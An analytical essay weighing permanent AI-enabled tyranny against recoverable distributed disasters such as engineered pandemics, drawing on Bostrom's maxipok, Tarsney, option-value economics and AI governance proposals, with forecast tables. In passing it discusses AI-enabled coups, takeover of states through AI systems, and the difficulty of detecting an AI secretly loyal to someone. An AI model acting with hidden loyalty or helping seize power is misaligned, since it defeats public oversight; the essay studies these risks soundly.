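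The calculation also assumes that the ruler stays open to changing his values. One reader of the debate pointed out that before the ruler asked the AI for help with moral reflection, he might ask it for a change to himself that made reflection very unlikely. If each request has a 1% chance a year, half of all bad rulers would never reform. Herd doubts that a secure ruler would commit himself to fixed values, since that means giving up freedom. But one such decision in centuries of rule would be enough, and the ruler might not understand what he was giving up.

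Permanence protects a good outcome only if good rulers stay good and bad ones improve. Herd expects this because he thinks most people who reflect for long enough would arrive at similar values, which he describes as roughly libertarian utilitarianism. They would care about everyone's wellbeing and freedom while keeping a large share of resources for themselves. When the same reader called this prediction far too specific, Herd replied that he didn't need anyone's values to change, because the average person already wishes others more good than ill. This more modest claim is easier to believe, but it gives no reason to hope that a bad ruler would improve, and Herd accepts that no amount of safety or information would change the worst ones.

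### Spreading power while hardening defences

Neither cousin_it nor Herd wants a world ruler or a superweapon in every home, and both would rather not build AI that could lead to either. They disagree about which danger is more avoidable. cousin_it thinks defence will keep up with attack, because one person's AI can cure a virus another person's AI created, and police drones can shoot down assassins' drones. Herd considers this a bet that every future weapon will be easier to stop than to use.

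To argue for spreading power, cousin_it says that famines killed many millions in India under British rule and stopped after independence. But independence gave Indians political power over their government, not access to dangerous technology. The example suggests that many people could share control over a few powerful AI systems without each having their own.

A commenter made a similar argument to Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on power concentration. The commenter thought that weapons with no workable defence would force governments to restrict the strongest AI, and that the useful question was how to put those few systems under wider political control, for example by having Congress vote on an AI's priorities. Hadshar agreed that some concentration, perhaps a lot, was probably necessary, though she was unsure. She suggested that society could also spread power while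 building up its defences, as long as no one's AI was far ahead of everyone else's.

The commenter doubted that defences would be enough on their own, because they would have to work against every cheap weapon a superintelligence could design. These include mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Deterrence works between a few nuclear powers but would fail among thousands of actors. Nobody can recall a powerful model once it has spread, so a government would have to keep such models restricted at least until the defences were in place.

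The arithmetic supports part of this argument. If there were ten kinds of superweapon and each had a 95% chance of having a good defence, the chance that all ten did would be only about 60%. But a government could restrict only the AI that existing defences couldn't handle, rather than all AI. As the commenter conceded, each new defence raises the level of AI that people can safely have. If cheap vaccines and protective equipment made engineered viruses manageable, only models that could design something worse would need restricting.

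*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of Bostrom's paper, points out that dangerous technologies have many possible antidotes, which is the main weakness in treating surveillance as the general answer. Strict control of laboratories might stop bioterrorism, but so might good enough vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems. Nielsen makes a related point about immunity: whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on the defences it meets, so the danger isn't fixed by the laws of nature. He adds that companies have too little reason to invest in protection that benefits everyone, and suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others. He hopes to keep most of what is valuable in liberal institutions while steering technology towards safety.

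The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* makes the case for central control on the grounds that defence takes more resources than attack. Defenders have to protect everything, while an attacker can target the weakest point or release two pandemics at once. Its author expects the United States and China to monopolise the most dangerous AI, and thinks most people might still live well because a few altruists among the rulers could provide for everyone.

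A commenter on the post replied that rulers respect people who can hurt them. On this view, firearms helped bring about democracy because a peasant could shoot a knight, and ordinary people will be safe from AI-backed rulers only if they can still threaten them. Unlike a gun aimed at a knight, a pathogen would spread through the whole population, and a ruler with his own vaccines and shelters would be among the last to die. Weapons that kill indiscriminately give people little protection against tyranny. Restricting them therefore reduces freedom less than the commenter fears, though the monitoring that enforces the restriction is a bigger threat to freedom than the restriction itself.

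In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) makes a more moderate argument against centralising for safety. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons, but objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who may do research on the best systems. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He proposes a well-funded research commons that would give independent scientists access to leading models and large amounts of computing power. He doesn't want openness regardless of the risks, but he doesn't explain how the commons would keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

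His argument is strongest where people can survive their mistakes. Engineers can learn from a plane crash because there are other planes, but nobody would learn from a pathogen that killed everyone. The same reasoning counts against having a single ruler, because nobody else could correct a serious mistake the ruler made about how people should live.

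## Bostrom's rule of avoiding permanent disaster first, and its critics

Another way to compare the two failures is to put avoiding permanent disaster ahead of everything else. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) proposed that people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok and offered it only as a rule of thumb, since people also have other moral aims.

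Maxipok differs from maximin, the better-known rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. No option eliminates the risk of extinction, so all have much the same worst case. Bostrom says maximin would therefore have us all enjoy ourselves as if there were no tomorrow.

### The argument from the size of the future

Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, ten million billion people could live on it. On those numbers, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point does as much good as saving 100 million lives. Settling space or running minds as software would allow far more people to live.

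Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the war that kills everyone ends human history.

By Bostrom's numbers, a war today that killed 99% of people would leave about eight billion dead, while extinction would mean the loss of over a million times as many lives, counting future people. If the war had a 1% chance of ending in permanent collapse, the expected loss of life from that chance would be more than 10,000 times the war's death toll.

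### Which outcomes count

Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Bostrom lists four, using the term "technological maturity" for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum possible:

- **human extinction** before technological maturity;
- **permanent stagnation**, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity;
- **flawed realisation**, in which humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have, with no way to put this right;
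- **subsequent ruination**, in which a good start at maturity is followed by permanent failure.

A lasting tyranny could be a case of either stagnation or flawed realisation. A world regime that blocked new technology would be a case of stagnation, and Bostrom notes that surveillance and chemical control of people's minds might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. A regime that developed every technology but used it badly would be a flawed realisation.

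Distributed failures also appear in several of Bostrom's classes of permanent disaster. Scattered attackers could cause extinction, or a collapse that never ends because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to repeat the attacks. Competition between rival factions could ruin a technologically mature civilisation that had begun well. Bostrom regards the other classes as about as serious as extinction.

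### Applying the rule to tyranny and pandemics

Clare puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at 0.3%. If there were also a 30% chance of a pandemic from which the world was certain to recover, preventing totalitarianism would still come first under maxipok, however many people the pandemic would kill. A policy that lowered the risk of totalitarianism to 0.2% but doubled the risk of the pandemic would count as an improvement under the rule.

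The ranking can change once recovery is uncertain. If 1% of such pandemics were permanent disasters, they would add 0.3 percentage points to the risk of existential catastrophe, the same as the tyranny. Across the earlier range of 0.1% to 5% for that share, the pandemic's contribution would run from a tenth of the tyranny's to five times as much.

Maxipok therefore does not support spreading AI widely as a general policy. If publishing a powerful model cut the risk of permanent tyranny by 0.2 percentage points but raised the risk of extinction by 0.3, the rule would forbid publication. If the two numbers were reversed, the rule would allow publication. Bostrom recognized this conflict in 2013, when he noted that monitoring the whole world to stop a dangerous invention would itself create a risk of permanent repression.

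The rule also treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad, which is a serious problem when one of them is tyranny. Someone following it would choose a 0.9% risk of everlasting torture over a 1% risk of painless extinction. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that certain states are much worse than death according to some theories, but he sets those theories aside. Anyone who mainly fears a cruel ruler would have to adjust the rule before using it.

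### Whether futures are either good or worthless

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi object that permanent changes can matter without being catastrophic. They imagine a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

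Maxipok favours the world government because it removes the only existential risk in the example. But the future's expected value is 99% of its full value without the government and 95% with it. Preventing extinction adds one percentage point, but making the surviving civilisation worse subtracts five.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok would be a sound guide if nearly all futures were either very good or close to worthless, whatever anyone did. Mild but permanent losses would then be very rare. They consider three reasons for believing that futures divide this way and find them inadequate.

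One argument is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually work out what is best and do it. But an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or refuse to listen to the arguments. Another argument is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would come close to. But badness probably has no such limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously. The last argument is that the best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, making any future without them almost worthless by comparison. The critics are undecided about this one, but point out that different groups might divide up space. If half the resources went to people who used them in the best way, the future would have about half its possible value.

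Defenders of maxipok can reply that a rule of thumb only needs to be right most of the time. Most changes that permanently worsen the future may destroy at least nine-tenths of its value, which would already make them existential catastrophes. If thousands of groups divided up space, their differences might average out, leaving survival as the main thing anyone could influence. Rival governments should also find it easier to agree on avoiding extinction than on which values to preserve.

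These replies work better for extinction than for dictatorship. Extinction leaves nothing, but MacAskill and Assadi point out that a permanent dictator could produce almost any result, from the worst possible to the best. The assumption that futures are all or nothing is therefore least plausible for concentrated failure, where one person's character could determine the outcome.

Rejecting maxipok on these grounds gives permanence a bigger role, because milder lasting changes now count too. In the earlier illustration, the risk of losing a single country carried the same expected loss as a 0.25% chance of losing everything, but losing a fifth of the future isn't drastic enough for maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi would prioritize any event where people's decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%, and the loss of that country would probably qualify.

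Their argument could also mean that some recoverable disasters matter more. A pandemic shortly before people make permanent decisions about AI or space, for example, could change who makes those decisions.

### How long a permanent difference lasts

Maxipok sharply separates permanent outcomes from all others. Tarsney's model in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* instead uses a yearly chance that something undoes the difference people made.

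One such event is a later disaster of the same kind. Suppose people prevent a permanent tyranny, but the free world still has a 1% chance each century of falling into an identical one. Preventing the first tyranny then gains only about 10,000 years of freedom on average, even though that tyranny would have lasted forever.

The table applies this to the 0.3% risk of tyranny and the 30% risk of a pandemic. It assumes that recovery takes about 50 years and that a year of tyranny is as bad as a year of recovery. The last column gives Tarsney's own results for $1 million spent on preventing extinction, assuming humanity eventually settles space. A score of 1 means the money does as much good as the same sum spent on public health.

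| Yearly chance of wiping out the difference | Average time it lasts | Expected loss from tyranny | Expected loss from pandemic | Tarsney's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 years | 3,000 years | 15 years | 47 million |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 300 years | 15 years | 33,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 30 years | 15 years | 3.3 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 3 years | 14 years | 0.0003 |
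| 0.01 | 100 years | 0.3 years | 10 years | 0.000001 |

The value of avoiding tyranny falls tenfold with each row, while the value of avoiding the pandemic hardly changes until the last row. The two are equal at a yearly rate of about 0.0002, or one chance in 5,000. Above that rate, the pandemic matters more, although the tyranny lasts far longer on average. Tarsney's scores fall faster because they include space settlement.

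Tarsney thinks the rate is probably higher for changes to institutions or values than for extinction, because people can more easily undo such changes or bring them about later. By that reasoning, a pathogen that could kill everyone deserves more weight than an equally likely dictatorship. MacAskill and Assadi describe the extreme version, in which only extinction has lasting effects. The right rule would then be to maximise the chance that civilisation survives, and preventing tyranny would matter only if tyranny made extinction more likely.

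They reject this because AI might enforce a constitution indefinitely and groups that settled distant star systems might be able to defend them forever. They think permanent lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. The difference in permanence between institutions and extinction would then be much smaller than history suggests.

Uncertainty about the rate strengthens the case for permanence, as it did with exit rates. With a 95% chance that the yearly rate is 0.01 and a 5% chance that it is 0.00001, the expected loss from tyranny is about 15 years, against about 10 for the pandemic. Tarsney similarly finds that small probabilities of a stable, spacefaring civilisation are enough to sustain the case for caring mainly about the far future, though he is uneasy about relying on them. He suggests that people who accept the case should perhaps think in thousands or millions of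 years rather than billions.

### High background risk

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that pessimism about humanity's survival weakens the case for preventing existential catastrophe. If other disasters are likely to destroy civilisation soon anyway, saving it from one of them gains less time. Pessimists usually assume that their view strengthens the case, since a bigger danger seems more worth fighting.

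Suppose every century that humanity survives is equally valuable, and the risk of extinction is the same in each. Removing all of this century's risk is then worth exactly one extra century on average, whether the risk was 20% or 1%. Removing a 20% risk is a larger reduction, but the future it protects would last only about five centuries on average, compared with about a hundred when the risk is 1%.

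If permanent tyranny would make the future worthless, removing a 0.3% risk of it would gain an expected 30 years with a background risk of 1% per century, but only one and a half years with a background risk of 20%. The expected loss from a 30% chance of a recoverable pandemic is about 14 or 15 years in both cases. So people who are most pessimistic about the combined risk from AI, war and disease have less reason to prioritize preventing permanent tyranny over preventing a pandemic.

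The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon be very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for this century and the next two, then 0.1% per century. Removing the 0.3% risk of tyranny now would gain about 190 years. If the dangerous period lasted ten centuries beyond this one, the gain would drop to about 34 years, and if it lasted twenty, to about five. The reply therefore depends on safety both arriving soon and lasting.

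Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports this hypothesis. Tarsney also gives reasons for caution. People a century ago could hardly have imagined most of today's worst dangers, and new technology may bring more. Settling space would protect people from asteroids, but much less from engineered pathogens or hostile AI.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the yearly risk of extinction could be low even if it never changes. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a risk of 0.1% a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought at least ten times too high. Someone who found 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible would expect civilisation to last about 5,500 years. On that estimate, the 0.3% risk of tyranny means an expected loss of about 17 years, compared with 15 for the pandemic. This is a fair answer to anyone certain of a short future,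 but the two losses are very close.

Background risk may also depend on who is in charge. A world regime strong enough to last might be very good at preventing extinction, while the free civilisation it replaced might have destroyed itself. In that case, the regime's years after the free civilisation would have ended count as a loss only if living under the regime is worse than nobody existing.

### Tiny probabilities

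If the future could hold ten million billion people, almost any chance of saving it can look worthwhile. In an example that includes software minds, Bostrom estimates that the future could hold at least 10^52 lives, and he assumes only a 1% chance that this figure is right. Even then, he says, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His inputs give an answer ten billion times larger. His conclusion is the same with either number, so it clearly depends little on careful measurement.

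Bostrom admits in a note that very small chances raise unresolved problems for this kind of reasoning. Tarsney suggests measuring how much a decision depends on them by removing the least likely extreme results, good and bad, from each option and seeing how much probability has to be removed before a different option comes out best. For his $1 million example, he thinks removing about one chance in a billion billion might be enough to change the best option on pessimistic assumptions, while it might take one in 100 million or more on optimistic ones.

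A government's choice about AI is rarely that extreme. A law that might reduce the chance of permanent tyranny by a tenth of a percentage point affects one possible future in a thousand, and people routinely insure against less likely events. The problem is harder for a single donor, whose money can change the odds only very slightly.

Tiny probabilities can still affect a government's calculation because the future could be very long. Suppose a tyranny has a 0.3% chance of arising and, if it arose, a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a trillion years. That possibility adds 3,000 years to the expected loss, 200 times as much as the pandemic. Nobody can show that the chance of lasting that long is one in a million rather than one in a billion, and the lower figure would reduce the 3,000 years to three.

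The same trillion years would also multiply the expected loss from any chance that the pandemic causes extinction. The length of the future therefore largely cancels out in a comparison between permanent tyranny and extinction, if both would last equally long. It most distorts comparisons between permanent and recoverable disasters, where an unprovable guess about the distant future can outweigh good evidence about the next few decades.

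Ignoring every probability below some threshold would avoid this, but there is no agreed threshold. A government that ignored each risk below one in a million could also ignore 10,000 separate risks with a combined chance of nearly 1%. Another option is to set an upper limit on how good a future can be, but this has the problem that MacAskill and Assadi raise about bad futures.

Poorly supported probabilities are also open to political abuse. Bostrom warns that people could use speculative dangers to justify expensive, oppressive security agencies and restrictions on civil liberties, and that this could easily increase existential risk. His warning is a practical reason, when choosing between concentrated and distributed AI, to demand better evidence for a claimed extinction risk if the proposed remedy would give someone lasting power.

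### The people a recoverable disaster would kill

Maxipok can also seem unfair to the victims of a disaster that humanity survives. Because the future could hold so many people, Bostrom claims that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than directly saving a billion lives. Someone about to die in a pandemic could reasonably object that future generations' prospects shouldn't cancel their own claim to protection.

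The objection is strong if only people alive today count. In expectation, a 30% chance of a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity means about 24 million deaths, and a 0.3% chance of world tyranny means about 24 million people living under it. Most people would rather live under a harsh government than die, so the pandemic would usually be worse.

Bostrom answers partly that technology could extend lives enormously. If people alive today might live for thousands of years, each of them could lose far more to a permanent tyranny than someone with forty years left loses to a pandemic. This argument is reasonable if an immortal dictator's subjects are immortal too, but ordinary people may never get the technology to extend their lives that far.

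Bostrom also argues that saving a billion lives would affect existential risk, and that this indirect effect almost certainly matters more than the lives themselves. Preventing a pandemic would normally both save lives and reduce existential risk, since a healthy and stable world should be better at avoiding permanent mistakes. But he allows that the indirect effect could be negative. In that case, saving a billion people could count as a harm under a literal reading of the rule, and few people would accept such a rule as a complete account of what they owe one another.

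People can care about humanity's long-term future without accepting that result. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases concern for the future on loyalty to a shared human project that includes justice, knowledge and the lives of our children. Allowing extinction or permanent tyranny would betray that project, but so would letting millions die on the grounds that their deaths would have no lasting effect on civilisation.

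Maxipok is compatible with such duties because it applies only to impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. A health minister has particular obligations to the people her government serves. She could accept Bostrom's argument about where a philanthropist should send the next million dollars and still refuse to leave her citizens without vaccines.

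## Option value: what economics says about irreversible choices

Economists have a more modest argument for caution about permanent choices than maxipok, which puts avoiding permanent disaster ahead of every other aim. They assign a value to keeping a choice open, and sometimes that value is less than what must be given up to do so.

The argument began with wilderness, which people can build on later but can't restore once they have built on it. In the early 1970s, many economic studies of the environment treated uncertain effects as if they were certain. A planner using that method would work out the average benefit of building and go ahead if it was positive. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this makes building look too good when people don't yet know what the land is worth and expect to find out. Leaving the land alone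 lets them decide whether to build after they learn more, and the average leaves out that advantage.

The economist Claude Henry proved a similar result the same year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The extra caution this value justifies is called the irreversibility effect.

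### What waiting is worth

Suppose an irreversible step has a 60% chance of being worth +6 and a 40% chance of being worth −8. Taking it now is worth

**0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 = +0.4**

That is positive, so the planner would go ahead. But someone who could wait to learn which case was true would take the step only in the good one. Waiting is worth

**0.6 × 6 − cost of delay = 3.6 − cost of delay**

so it is better whenever delay costs less than 3.2. This limit is simply the 40% chance of losing 8, which is the expected loss that waiting avoids.

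The step might be to put all advanced AI under a single authority. In the good case, the authority stays accountable and prevents mass attacks. In the bad case, it becomes a tyranny that nobody can remove. The cost of delay is the harm from misuse that the authority would have prevented in the meantime. (To avoid counting this harm twice, let the +6 and −8 cover only what happens after the waiting period.)

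If the wait lasted five years and an attack were as bad as the tyranny, waiting would still be better unless the risk of an attack exceeded about 8% a year. Righetti's estimate for his AI scenario is about 1%, and his typical epidemic is far less bad than a permanent tyranny. These numbers strongly favour waiting, but this result depends on a very high chance of tyranny. If that chance were 25%, Caplan's figure for a single world state, the limit on the harm from delay would fall from 3.2 to 2. At 5%, it would be 0.4.

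### The same argument against publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible too, because nobody can recall the copies. Using the same invented numbers, suppose publication is worth +6 if society's defences cope and wide access does a lot of good, and −8 if the model lets attackers do lasting damage. A temporary restriction is then better than immediate publication unless the harm from delay exceeds 3.2. That harm now includes the research outsiders can't do and the power the model's owners gain while they alone control it.

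*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a similar approach, a tiered system that allows developers to publish weights where it is safe and defers publication where it isn't, with concrete, testable safety criteria for each decision. The criteria are important for anyone worried about concentrated power, because without them a company could call its restriction temporary indefinitely.

Someone who fears tyranny can therefore use option value to argue against a central authority, and someone who fears pandemics can use it to argue against open weights. Both can be right, and together their arguments favour holding off on both steps, perhaps with several regulated companies that keep their strongest models private, which is close to what Davidson prefers.

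### When waiting closes off options too

That arrangement may not stay neutral for long. If a few companies keep the best models to themselves for ten years, it may become impossible to take power away from them, while powerful AI that spreads during that time may become impossible to control. The OECD makes the general point that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the harm it is meant to prevent.

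Let u be the chance that people could undo central control after finding that it was a mistake, which would bring its value back to zero. Let w be the chance that they could still introduce it later if they waited. Then

**Centralise now = 0.4 + 3.2u**

**Wait = 3.6w − cost of delay**

| Chance of undoing central control (u) | Chance it is still possible later (w) | Centralise now | Wait, before the cost of delay | Waiting is better if delay costs less than |
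|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 75% | 0.72 | 2.7 | 1.98 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | Never better |
| 0 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.36 | Never better |

In the bottom row, nobody can undo central control, yet centralising now is slightly better because waiting is also nearly irreversible. If both choices were completely irreversible, later information would be useless and only the ordinary averages would matter.

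So a choice's permanence isn't enough reason to reject it when the alternative may be permanent too. People have to estimate how hard each one would be to reverse, which for central control depends on the regime's exit rate.

### Learning, acting and wanting to act

The irreversibility effect requires useful information to arrive while people wait. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed this information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If trying central control were the only way to learn whether it works, people would learn nothing by waiting. They would face the same +0.4 gamble later and would have lost something by delaying.

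A small trial could solve that problem. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how firms adopt AI and contrasts pure waiting, which teaches a firm nothing about its own use of the technology, with a limited pilot, from which it can learn. In the example, a pilot that risked a tenth of the stakes and revealed how the rest would go would be worth 3.28, compared with 0.4 for committing fully at once.

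But a pilot might be misleading about the risk of tyranny. A small authority may behave well because courts, rivals and other countries can still remove it. The pilot could show whether an agency was competent at screening DNA orders, but not what its leaders would do with unlimited power.

The information must also be good enough to change the decision. If a test correctly identifies the good or bad case 80% of the time, the largest loss from delay that still makes waiting worthwhile drops from 3.2 to 1.84. At 60% accuracy, it drops to 0.48. Below about 53%, a bad result wouldn't be convincing enough to change the decision to go ahead, so the test would be worthless. This is a serious problem for questions that are hard to test, such as whether an AI system is secretly loyal to someone.

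People must then be able to act on what they learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites an earlier finding that a series of decisions counts as a real option only if there is a credible right to choose later, a limit on the possible loss, and a meaningful decision left to make. A government that plans to regulate AI "when the evidence is in" has no such option if it will have lost track of the computers by then.

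Finally, waiting helps only if the people choosing want the good outcome. A leader or a few companies that control a state may learn that central control would be terrible for everyone else and introduce it anyway. If there were a 50% chance of that, the acceptable loss from delay would halve to 1.6. If it were certain, waiting would have no value. It could even do harm, because an aspiring ruler would learn how to avoid resistance while the public was learning about the danger.

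### Epstein's exceptions

The effect can fail even when all these conditions hold. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) asked how the prospect of learning more later should change what people do now. He proved that for an all-or-nothing choice like the one in the example, this prospect can only discourage the irreversible option. Nobody can use later information after an irreversible step, so expecting to learn more can raise the value of staying flexible but doesn't change the value of the step. If flexibility is better when people expect to learn a little, it is therefore also better when they expect to learn a lot.

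Most decisions about AI are matters of degree, such as how much authority to give a regulator or how capable a model must be before its weights are kept private. Epstein found that the effect still holds for some such choices. A planner who can pave any share of some farmland should pave less now if better information is coming. But the information matters only if it might change the later decision. If the planner would leave the remaining farmland alone after reading either of two reports, being able to tell the reports apart doesn't affect how much to pave today.

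His first exception is saving. Spending money is irreversible, so someone who expects to learn more about investment returns has a reason to keep more money to invest. But someone who will have better information can also expect to be better off later, which is a reason to spend now. The result depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect better information save more if their relative risk aversion is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

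Similarly, a government that expected to become much better at detecting attacks might reasonably accept more risk today, because it would rely less on today's precautions later. This is only an analogy, since Epstein's result is about a particular model of household saving.

The other exception is a firm that must order machines before it learns the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines and vice versa, the firm orders fewer machines when it expects to learn more about the price. If they can't, it may order more, because extra workers would be of little use without machines. An irreversible purchase can therefore make later information more useful. Equipment for monitoring AI chips might do the same, since a government without it may be unable to respond to bad news. But a future ruler could misuse the equipment, as with Bostrom's ready-made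 surveillance system.

Later work has narrowed the exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect is more common than economists had generally recognised, and extends Epstein's test to problems where one period's benefits depend on what happens in another. The effect holds if information becomes more valuable as people have more flexibility, but fails if people are very unwilling to trade wellbeing in one period for wellbeing in another. This matches the saving example, because a risk aversion above 1 in Epstein's model means that unwillingness. A later version, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, defines the effect more generally.

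### How much to pay for reversibility

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) turns the economic argument into a proposed rule for governments, the "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle". Under this principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or large it is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. He applies this to climate change, endangered species and genetically modified food, among other cases.

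Treating reversibility as an option puts a limit on its value, which a rule that always favoured the reversible choice would ignore. In the simple example, a government should accept a loss of up to 3.2 to avoid committing itself now. If keeping AI development divided among several companies added 1 in harm from misuse, the government should keep it divided. If it added 4, the government should centralise despite the risk of tyranny.

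Sunstein has a separate "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle", which calls for special precautions against the worst case. He argues that people sometimes underestimate the expected harm from truly catastrophic events, that politicians put off precautions that must be paid for long before they bring benefits, and that risk, where the odds are known, differs from uncertainty, where they are not. These arguments support spending more to prevent both lasting tyranny and engineered pandemics, but they don't show which should come first. They are also hard to apply to a measure that makes one catastrophe less likely and the other more likely.

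Sunstein's later article *Irreversibility* (2010) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time doesn't run backwards. He distinguishes the value of staying flexible from the idea that some losses are unique and nothing can make up for them. Deaths in a pandemic are irreversible because nothing can make up for them, even if civilisation recovers completely. Calling distributed failures "recoverable" can hide this. In the expected-loss formula, the deaths belong in the badness of the event, s, rather than in its exit rate, so they can get full weight without treating the pandemic as permanent.

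### Option value in recent AI policy

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) applies these ideas to a regulator and an AI firm. People learn about the technology partly by scaling it up, which they can't reverse, and partly by waiting, which delays its benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator. It also gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly, so it tends to take too much risk.

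They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm can scale the technology in each period, which changes as evidence comes in. This holds whatever the firm knows and however risk-loving it is. The regulator doesn't need to find out why a firm stays below the cap, because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so anything worrying enough to slow it down should worry society too. When the technology can grow only in a finite number of steps, this is the only policy with the same guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

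The model handles a reckless company well, but it assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society. That assumption fails in a coup led by the government. An official who can change the speed limit could let a friendly company race ahead while holding back its competitors, so the policy needs some outside check on whoever sets the limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, also say that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot. The lessons are a fair point in favour of continuing, but the lack of harm is weaker evidence. In the earlier example, acting immediately turns out well 60% of the time, even if a delay would have done so little harm that waiting was the better decision.

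Other work considers which options to keep open within a particular strategy. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that the leaders of an American government project should remain able to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if they get compelling evidence that doing so safely isn't feasible. They would need emergency procedures for pausing and plans for negotiating with rival countries. This is sensible, but it protects only the option to stop building AGI. Leaders could pause the project and keep all the power it had given them.

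Researchers who want a worldwide halt have made a similar case. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that a halt is not politically possible yet and proposes preparing an "Off Switch" so that governments could impose one later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should preserve this ability even if they don't think restrictions are justified today. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risk of extinction from AI.

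His proposed halt would ban training runs above a certain size, and inspectors would enforce it by watching large clusters of AI chips. This looks feasible now because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and a few companies make nearly all the best ones. But better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates Barnett cites. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 40 after five years. At the fastest, it would need about three after two years. The chance of acting later, w in the earlier formula, could therefore fall quickly, and Barnett warns that nobody may be able to tell when it has reached zero.

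He lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. One is publishing a catastrophically dangerous model. Another is training one, even if the company keeps it private, because a government couldn't prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. This suggests that restricting the publication of model weights, the usual concern, wouldn't be enough to keep the option open.

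The list includes ways of losing the power to restrain AI but omits ways of losing the power to remove whoever restrains it. The monitoring system would create some of the second danger, since a government that knew what every large cluster was doing would find it easier to keep advanced AI for itself. Barnett also rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible. Influence gained through lobbying may be reversible, but a takeover of the state by company leaders using their AI systems would not be.

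## The estimates on one scale

Forecasters have published figures for periods from one year to a thousand, and for events from a bad epidemic to the end of humanity. The table converts their figures to 30 years and to a century, assuming a constant yearly risk. Figures marked ≈ are results of this conversion, and no forecaster has endorsed them.

| Estimate | Event | Area | Published figure | Permanent by definition? | 30 years | 100 years |
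|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Totalitarian government lasting at least 1,000 years | World | 5% in 1,000 years | Close to it | ≈0.15% | ≈0.5% |
| Clare | Totalitarian regime that entrenches itself indefinitely | All or much of the world | 0.3% in about 100 years | Yes | ≈0.09% | 0.3% |
| Davidson | AI-enabled coup | United States | 10% in 30 years | No | 10% | ≈30% |
| Parry and colleagues, after the laboratory trial | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | World | 0.2% in 2028 | No | ≈6% | ≈18% |
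| Williams and colleagues, baseline | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | World | 0.3% in 2028 | No | ≈9% | ≈26% |
| Righetti, AI scenario | Epidemic that an individual or small group starts | World | 1.05% a year | No | ≈27% | ≈65% |
| Williams and colleagues, AI matches virologists | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | World | 1.5% in 2028 | No | ≈36% | ≈78% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | World | 0.8% by 2100 | No | ≈0.3% | ≈1.0% |
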